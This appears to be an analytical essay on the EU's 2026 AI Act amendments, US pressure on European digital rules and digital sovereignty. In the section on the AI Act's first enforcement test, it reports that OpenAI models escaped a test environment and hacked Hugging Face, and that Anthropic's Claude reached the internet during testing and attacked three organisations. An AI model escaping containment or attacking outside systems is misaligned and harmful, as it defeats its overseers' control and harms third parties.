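Torreblanca writes that the proposals would slow the phasing-in of duties for "high-risk and general-purpose systems". This is correct for high-risk systems but misleading for general-purpose AI, because most readers will think he means the rules for the large models behind chatbots. Those rules had applied since August 2025, as the European Commission notes in its proposal, and the omnibus did not suspend them. Bruegel's *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2025) confirms that the delay doesn't affect a general-purpose model unless it is used in a high-risk area.

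His sentence is true in one narrow sense. The AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that machines can recognise them as artificial. The Commission proposed a short grace period for this one duty, giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to comply. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, these include general-purpose AI systems, the products that companies build on general-purpose models.

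The error matters because Torreblanca presents the package as a gift to American big tech. The companies that train the largest models got no relief from the duties that apply specifically to them. The postponement helps every provider of high-risk systems, including European firms that make hiring software or medical devices. His charge of deregulation fits the GDPR draft better, since looser rules on training data most benefit companies that already hold a lot of it.

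He also leaves out the transfer of powers to the AI Office, which bears directly on his complaint about Ireland. If a company runs a chatbot on a model it trained itself, the AI Office in Brussels would supervise it, wherever in Europe the company has its headquarters. The Commission estimated that it would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff for its new tasks. But central supervision would also give more cases to the body that Torreblanca thinks is too cautious with American companies.

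### What the EU adopted in 2026

Parliament and the member states agreed on the AI half of the package on 7 May 2026. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council approved it on 29 June. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the duties for high-risk AI systems would have begun.

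Legislators rejected the idea of a start date that depended on standards and set fixed dates in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026):

| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of synthetic content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
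| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

The final text is less deregulatory than the draft Torreblanca attacked. It adds a ban, after a scandal over sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Providers must still register systems they have judged not to be high-risk, though with less paperwork. Companies keep a duty on AI literacy, but only to "take measures to support" it, not to guarantee that any employee reaches a given level.

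Some of the changes remove the kind of overlap that Torreblanca agrees should go. AI in machinery will come under the EU's machinery law, to which the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements by August 2028. The Commission can also lift particular AI Act duties for other products where existing product law protects people at least as well.

The delay may still extend beyond the new dates. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. An employer could buy a hiring tool in 2029 that has never met the high-risk requirements if the tool first went on sale in November 2027. Developers revise AI products often, so many will lose this exemption quickly, but it gives them a reason to launch before the deadline and change little afterwards.

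The GDPR half of the package has moved more slowly. At the end of March 2026, Parliament and the Council had not started negotiating it.

### Do the rules cost more than they are worth?

Regulation can do economic harm even if, as Torreblanca claims, it is not the main cause of Europe's lag. Bruegel, an economics think tank in Brussels, cites a 2023 research review by the economist Garrett Johnson, which found that the GDPR had reduced investment in digital services in the EU, raised prices for consumers, and helped to concentrate user data in big technology firms at the expense of smaller ones. The last finding is the hardest to reconcile with Torreblanca's view of European rules as a defence against concentrated market power. Unlike a start-up, a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and new systems over hundreds of millions of users.

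Bruegel's other example partly supports Torreblanca. Several advanced AI models reached Europe almost a year late because national data protection authorities disagreed about whether developers could train on public social media posts. Bruegel blames the delays on uncertainty caused by divided authority, which is close to his complaint about uneven enforcement. The omnibus would settle this question by allowing such training under conditions, including a right to opt out.

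None of this measures the effect of the AI Act. The Act's high-risk duties have not yet begun and will apply to far fewer businesses than the GDPR does, but among those businesses they could still favour large companies in the same way.

Several critics think the omnibus did too little. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls its changes "more cosmetic than real". She argues that the demands on high-risk systems remain excessive and that Brussels has only bought time. The Spanish economist Judith Arnal (2026), in *La propuesta de la Comisión Europea para la simplificación de la normativa*, welcomes the package as a first correction to the most complex body of digital law in the world, but considers the work unfinished.

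Bruegel argues that the AI omnibus could even prolong uncertainty, because the Commission promised more guidelines on top of the roughly two dozen legal acts and guidelines that the AI Act already required, and the new ones may be out of date by the time they appear. Bruegel would prefer regulatory sandboxes open to AI development in general. Torreblanca and Verdi agree with it on sandboxes, but the 2026 amendment gave national authorities more time to set them up. Bruegel also expects the market to punish bad models before regulators can. That is plausible for a chatbot that annoys its users, but much less so for a hiring tool, because the employer buys it and rejected applicants can't take their business elsewhere.

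The Commission's estimate that the whole package would save businesses €5 billion by 2029 is also doubtful. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) objects that this figure counts savings but not costs, such as what companies spend on adapting to the new rules or what authorities spend when they have less information. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment, on the grounds that the changes were technical and left no real options to compare, though a 16-month postponement of safety rules is hard to describe as technical.

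The Commission projected that the AI draft alone would save €297 million to €433 million, and attributed €223 million a year to ending the AI literacy duty. If both figures are annual, that change accounted for between half and three quarters of the projected savings, and legislators then largely reversed it. Keeping the registration requirement was clearly the better choice, because ending it would have saved €100 per company, or €148,500 a year across the EU, and made it harder for the public and the authorities to see which providers had exempted themselves.

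The Delors Centre shares Torreblanca's suspicion about who gains from looser rules, arguing that vague exceptions favour companies with large legal departments. An alliance of small European technology firms also warned the Commission against creating new advantages for "foreign tech incumbents". Together with the research on the GDPR, this suggests that unclear rules can favour the largest companies whether the rules are strict or loose. Small firms probably need clear and stable rules more than lenient ones.

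### Simplification and credibility

Torreblanca discussed the omnibus with Bradford on 12 January 2026, in an online session for about 30 people that ECFR organised with Aspen Institute España. *Thrown under the omnibus* was one of the two set texts. The session followed the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what, so the published summary cannot show where Torreblanca and Bradford differed. Both had already argued that regulation is not the main reason for Europe's lag, and the organisers list no speaker there to defend the Commission.

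The summary in Aspen Institute España's *European Technological Sovereignty* (2026) repeats much of Torreblanca's diagnosis and adds that bankruptcy laws punish failed entrepreneurs too harshly. It also ties the omnibus to the Brussels effect, which it says depends on credible enforcement and the legitimacy of rules that protect rights, as well as on market size. If companies see enforcement as weak, they may treat the risk of breaking the rules as a manageable cost. Torreblanca also fears that foreign governments will take concessions as an invitation to press harder.

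Under the AI Act's new timetable, a competitor that did nothing gained 16 months over a firm that prepared for August 2026. The firm that prepared spent its money early, and the Delors Centre notes that it may now have to pay again to adapt to the amended rules. After this delay, neither company has much reason to redesign its products for customers outside the EU until it is sure that the next deadline, in December 2027, will hold.

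## 2025 to 2026: US pressure and the case for industrial capacity

Torreblanca's warning that concessions invite more pressure is about the United States. In February 2025, Donald Trump told his commerce and treasury secretaries to respond to what he called European "extortion" of American technology companies. Since then, Torreblanca has written less about how Europe can export its rules and more about how it can stay free to make them.

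Torreblanca makes the argument in two closely related texts. *Defending EU Democracy and Sovereignty from the New Geopolitics of Technology* (2025) appeared in a Brazilian foreign policy journal. Spain's defence ministry published a longer version, *Power, Geopolitics, Sovereignty and Technology*, in 2026.

### How Europe became exposed

Torreblanca thinks European policy rested on the unspoken assumption that Europe could enjoy advanced digital services without building a comparable industry. For years this seemed true, because American platforms wanted European customers and accepted stricter rules than they faced at home. In his account, the rivalry between the United States and China then weakened the assumption in three phases.

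In the first phase, Washington pressed Europe to drop Chinese suppliers, especially in 5G networks. The pressure began under Trump's first administration and grew under Joe Biden, who added export controls on advanced chips and AI. Washington then used Europe's remaining dependence on American technology to challenge European rules and seek exemptions for American companies. Finally, it demanded that Brussels align its standards with American ones.

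This history fits some technologies better than others. In 5G, the main alternatives to Huawei were Sweden's Ericsson and Finland's Nokia, so the first phase probably made Europe less dependent on outsiders. In cloud computing and AI, Europe has no suppliers of comparable size, and a government that avoids Chinese products mostly ends up with American ones. Torreblanca is also vague about the second phase, since he doesn't name any exemption that an American company obtained.

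Torreblanca thinks today's dependence is deeper than earlier kinds because private companies run services that no government could replace in a crisis. In the Second World War, governments converted car factories to military production fairly quickly, but governments today could not do the same with a cloud network. In September 2022 Elon Musk ordered limits on Ukraine's access to Starlink, the satellite system its army used for communications, and said he feared nuclear escalation. Torreblanca calls this a turning point for the EU.

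Another of his examples complicates the case for European industry, because Europe gave way to the US despite owning a technology that the whole world needed. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, but the Dutch government restricted its sales to China under American pressure. Torreblanca says this concerned extreme ultraviolet machines, but the Netherlands had kept those out of China since 2019, and the 2024 decision he cites covered an older type.

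### Two cases of technological coercion

In 2025 the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, Karim Khan, lost his Microsoft email account. The United States had sanctioned him after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Torreblanca writes that Washington forced Microsoft to withdraw the service, and concludes that American companies must obey such orders first and challenge them in court later, even when the customer is an international institution in Europe.

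News reports support the core of this account, but Microsoft disputes part of it. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Khan had lost access to his email. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to his disconnection. The sanctions therefore cut off one official's email but did not shut down the court. Torreblanca also says the case proves that European alternatives would not be available soon. That is probably right for large-scale cloud computing, but by the end of October 2025 the court had decided to replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

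The second case is more direct. On 24 November 2025, five days after the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick met European ministers in Brussels. According to Torreblanca's ECFR commentary on the omnibus, Lutnick made weakening the Digital Services Act (DSA) and Digital Markets Act (DMA) a condition for any cut in the 50 percent tariffs on European steel and aluminium. Teresa Ribera, a vice-president of the Commission, called this "blackmail". Press reports from the time confirm that Lutnick linked tariffs to digital rules, although he said he wanted a more "balanced" approach, not repeal.

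The two disputes in Torreblanca's account concern online platforms, competition and a court rather than the AI Act. But they show that Washington is willing to use steel tariffs against digital laws, which makes similar pressure over the AI Act plausible. Americans have also objected to the Act. Vice-President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

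### Neither the American nor the Chinese model

Torreblanca wants an open, rules-based order in which countries can buy technology without giving the seller power over their politics. He does not think either leading power offers this.

Torreblanca describes an American model that covers nearly every layer of technology, from satellites and submarine cables to cloud services and AI. Private companies own most of it, but he thinks they are merging with the state, and he is particularly worried about the Pentagon's ties to the defence technology firms Palantir and Anduril. China has pursued self-sufficiency through state investment and industrial espionage, and has kept the main American platforms out of its market. It also sells surveillance technology abroad, often with cheap loans, and imports the raw materials its industry needs. Torreblanca compares this exchange to a new form of digital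 colonialism.

The United States and China can now each offer their allies a complete set of technologies that excludes the other's products. Torreblanca fears that Europe will become a "digital colony", so dependent on foreign technology that it can no longer make its own political choices. He thinks Europe is more vulnerable to the United States than to China because it depends far more on American technology.

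### The programme

His first proposal is a European industrial base, often called the "Eurostack". He takes the priorities from the Commission's instructions to its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen: supercomputing, semiconductors, cloud computing, AI, quantum computing, space, connected devices and genomics. He does not rank them, although the list is very long for a bloc short of capital.

Since new industries take years to build, Torreblanca also wants protection in the meantime. The EU should:

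- use trade policy, since the United States sells Europe more digital services than it buys and so has something to lose
- enforce competition law more strongly, to reduce the platforms' market power and the political power that comes with it
- create common fiscal instruments to pay for strategic technology
- consider "European preference" clauses, which favour European suppliers, and restrictions on foreign ones in critical sectors

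The EU already has a legal tool against some of this pressure, the anti-coercion instrument, which has been in force since December 2023. Once a qualified majority of member states agrees that economic coercion has taken place, the EU can respond with tariffs, limits on services or exclusion from public contracts. It had not used the instrument when Torreblanca wrote. He blames the EU's weakness on a lack of both political will and technology.

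Torreblanca's most controversial comparison is between American and Chinese suppliers. Europe restricted Chinese companies because Chinese law can compel them to help the intelligence services. He argues that American law has comparable reach abroad, so the EU should also assess the risk of relying on American cloud providers. The comparison is fair on legal powers. It leaves out that American companies can challenge their government in independent courts, although winning later is little help to a customer who has already lost the service.

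These proposals also show how far his view has moved since 2024. Torreblanca and Verdi then described economic security as one of three dilemmas, since Europe had to reduce dangerous dependencies and still benefit from an open economy, but they were confident that "positive-sum" policies could resolve it. European preference is harder to call positive-sum, because a hospital that must buy European may pay more for a worse product. It also resembles the closed technological blocs that Torreblanca criticises. The dilemma is easier to manage if preference covers only a few critical services, such as defence networks or identity systems.

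The third part of the programme is to defend elections. Musk backed the far-right Alternative for Germany before the German election of February 2025, and Torreblanca reads the US national security strategy of December 2025 as open support for parties close to Trump. He wants the EU to use the DSA, the DMA and its new "democratic shield", which treats elections as critical infrastructure. In *Musk's war on European democracy*, he also calls on the EU to open up X in response to interference through the platform.

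Finally, he wants the EU to work with other middle powers, such as Brazil, India and Japan, which neither lead nor control the key technologies. Brazil has a clear interest in this because in July 2025 Trump announced a 50 percent tariff on its goods, partly over Brazilian court orders against American social media companies. Torreblanca points to the EU's digital alliance with Latin America and the Caribbean, and to work on AI rules in the OECD, the G7 and the G20. The digital alliance looks like the better option, because the United States belongs to the other three and held the G20 presidency in 2026. The defence ministry version omits the proposal for coalitions and keeps the other three parts.

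### Can a dependent Europe enforce its rules?

Torreblanca says that dependence exposes Europe to coercion, and also that Europe should enforce its laws against the companies it depends on. These positions seem incompatible, because strict enforcement could be reckless if Washington can retaliate through tariffs or cloud services.

Torreblanca argues that giving way is worse. Enforcement is one of the EU's few real sources of power, and he argues that surrendering it would increase the pressure "by confirming that technological dependence can translate into political subordination". Lutnick's demand came days after the Commission had offered to loosen its digital laws. Torreblanca sees the same mistake in the trade deal the EU accepted at Turnberry, Trump's golf resort in Scotland, in the summer of 2025.

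The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The EU benefited from the Turnberry deal, getting a 15 percent tariff on most goods instead of the 30 percent Trump had threatened. Firmness has also brought retaliation. Less than three weeks after the Commission fined X in December 2025, the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the DSA, from entering the country. If pressure comes whether or not Europe yields, yielding on digital rules gains it little, which supports a weaker version of Torreblanca's claim.

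PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Get over your X* opens with the worst threat, an imaginary order that lets Trump shut off American cloud and AI services to foreigners. Such an order would also hurt the United States, because American companies would lose some of their best customers and the rest of the world would look for other suppliers. Smaller measures, such as tariffs or sanctions on individuals, are more likely, and Europe can survive those.

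The EU has also shown that it can still act. *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that the EU fined big technology companies billions of euros in a single week in July 2026.

### What a large AI provider might do

Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. Suppose this company makes €3 billion a year in profit from European customers and would have to spend €400 million to comply.

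The company could comply everywhere, which is the Brussels effect, or make a separate version for Europe. A separate version is cheap if the rule requires a label but expensive if it imposes duties on training and testing. Leaving Europe makes little sense on these figures, since the company would give up €3 billion every year to avoid a smaller fine.

The fourth option, which the original theory of the Brussels effect barely covers, is to ask Washington for help. If the company expects a 50% chance of the maximum fine, its expected cost is €750 million and it should comply. If American pressure reduces that chance to 20%, the expected cost falls to €300 million, and it is cheaper to take the risk. Washington can therefore weaken the AI Act without changing its text. The cost of the trade dispute falls on European steelmakers and their American customers rather than on the company.

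The Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market, which is a stronger threat than a fine because it would put the whole €3 billion a year at stake. The threat is more believable if European customers have another supplier, which is the best reason to combine enforcement with industrial policy, as Torreblanca does.

### The first test of the AI Act

The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026. It can also evaluate models itself, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models started with only 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

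The AI Office's first cases concern two American companies. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to the Euronews report *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said the first requests under the Act went to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

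Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It has also asked whether the attacks affected any organisations based in the EU.

The legal case is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. But the Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess dangers that may arise from a model's development, not only from its sale or use. The Commission could argue that a company with a model already on sale in Europe failed in this duty.

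If that argument succeeds, it could have a large effect outside Europe, because a laboratory in San Francisco can't contain its models for Europeans alone and would have to improve its testing for everyone. But the EU would also be regulating what happens inside American laboratories, and Washington already complains that European rules reach too far beyond Europe's borders. These cases will test Torreblanca's advice more directly than anything he has written on the AI Act.

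### Can Europe afford sovereignty?

Several critics share Torreblanca's diagnosis but doubt that Europe will act on it. A column in Invertia (2026), a Spanish business publication, says that Europe has spent years making up for its industrial weakness with "regulatory hypertrophy". It argues that sovereignty depends on who controls data centres and computing power, not on speeches. The headline of El Español's *La soberanía digital* (2026) calls digital sovereignty something everyone venerates and nobody wants to pay for.

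Torreblanca would agree with much of this. He says that regulation is not enough and that European alternatives will take an enormous amount of money, time and political effort, but he doesn't estimate the cost. A 2025 report for Germany's Bertelsmann Foundation put the cost of a Eurostack at about €300 billion over ten years. Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent company Alphabet and Meta together invested more than that in 2025 alone, mostly in data centres and equipment. Europe is very unlikely to match them in all eight fields on Torreblanca's list.

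Europe may not need to catch up. New Direction, a conservative think tank in Brussels, calls self-sufficiency materially unattainable and defines sovereignty as the ability to choose, to resist coercion and to act with some independence in a crisis. This is close to Torreblanca's definition, and achieving it would cost much less than catching up. A ministry that can move its records to a European cloud within a few months is hard to coerce, even if that cloud is slower than Amazon's. So is an organisation that can download AI models and run them on its own servers, though the chips would still mostly be American.

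Bruegel (2025) likewise recommends reducing dependence in critical areas over the medium term while preparing to respond quickly to threats. A policy brief summarised on era.gv.at (2026), an Austrian research portal, recommends that Europe consider not only imports but also who controls knowledge, patents and companies' research decisions. It also recommends concentrating money in a few EU-level projects. Torreblanca's programme needs funding to be concentrated in this way too.

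The Commission has taken up much of this agenda. Muñoz (2026), in *Europe does not want to depend on foreign technology*, reports that the Commission wants European capacity in semiconductors, cloud computing and AI. Member states will still have to agree on who pays and where the factories go. A French or German government may prefer a national champion to a better supplier in another member state.
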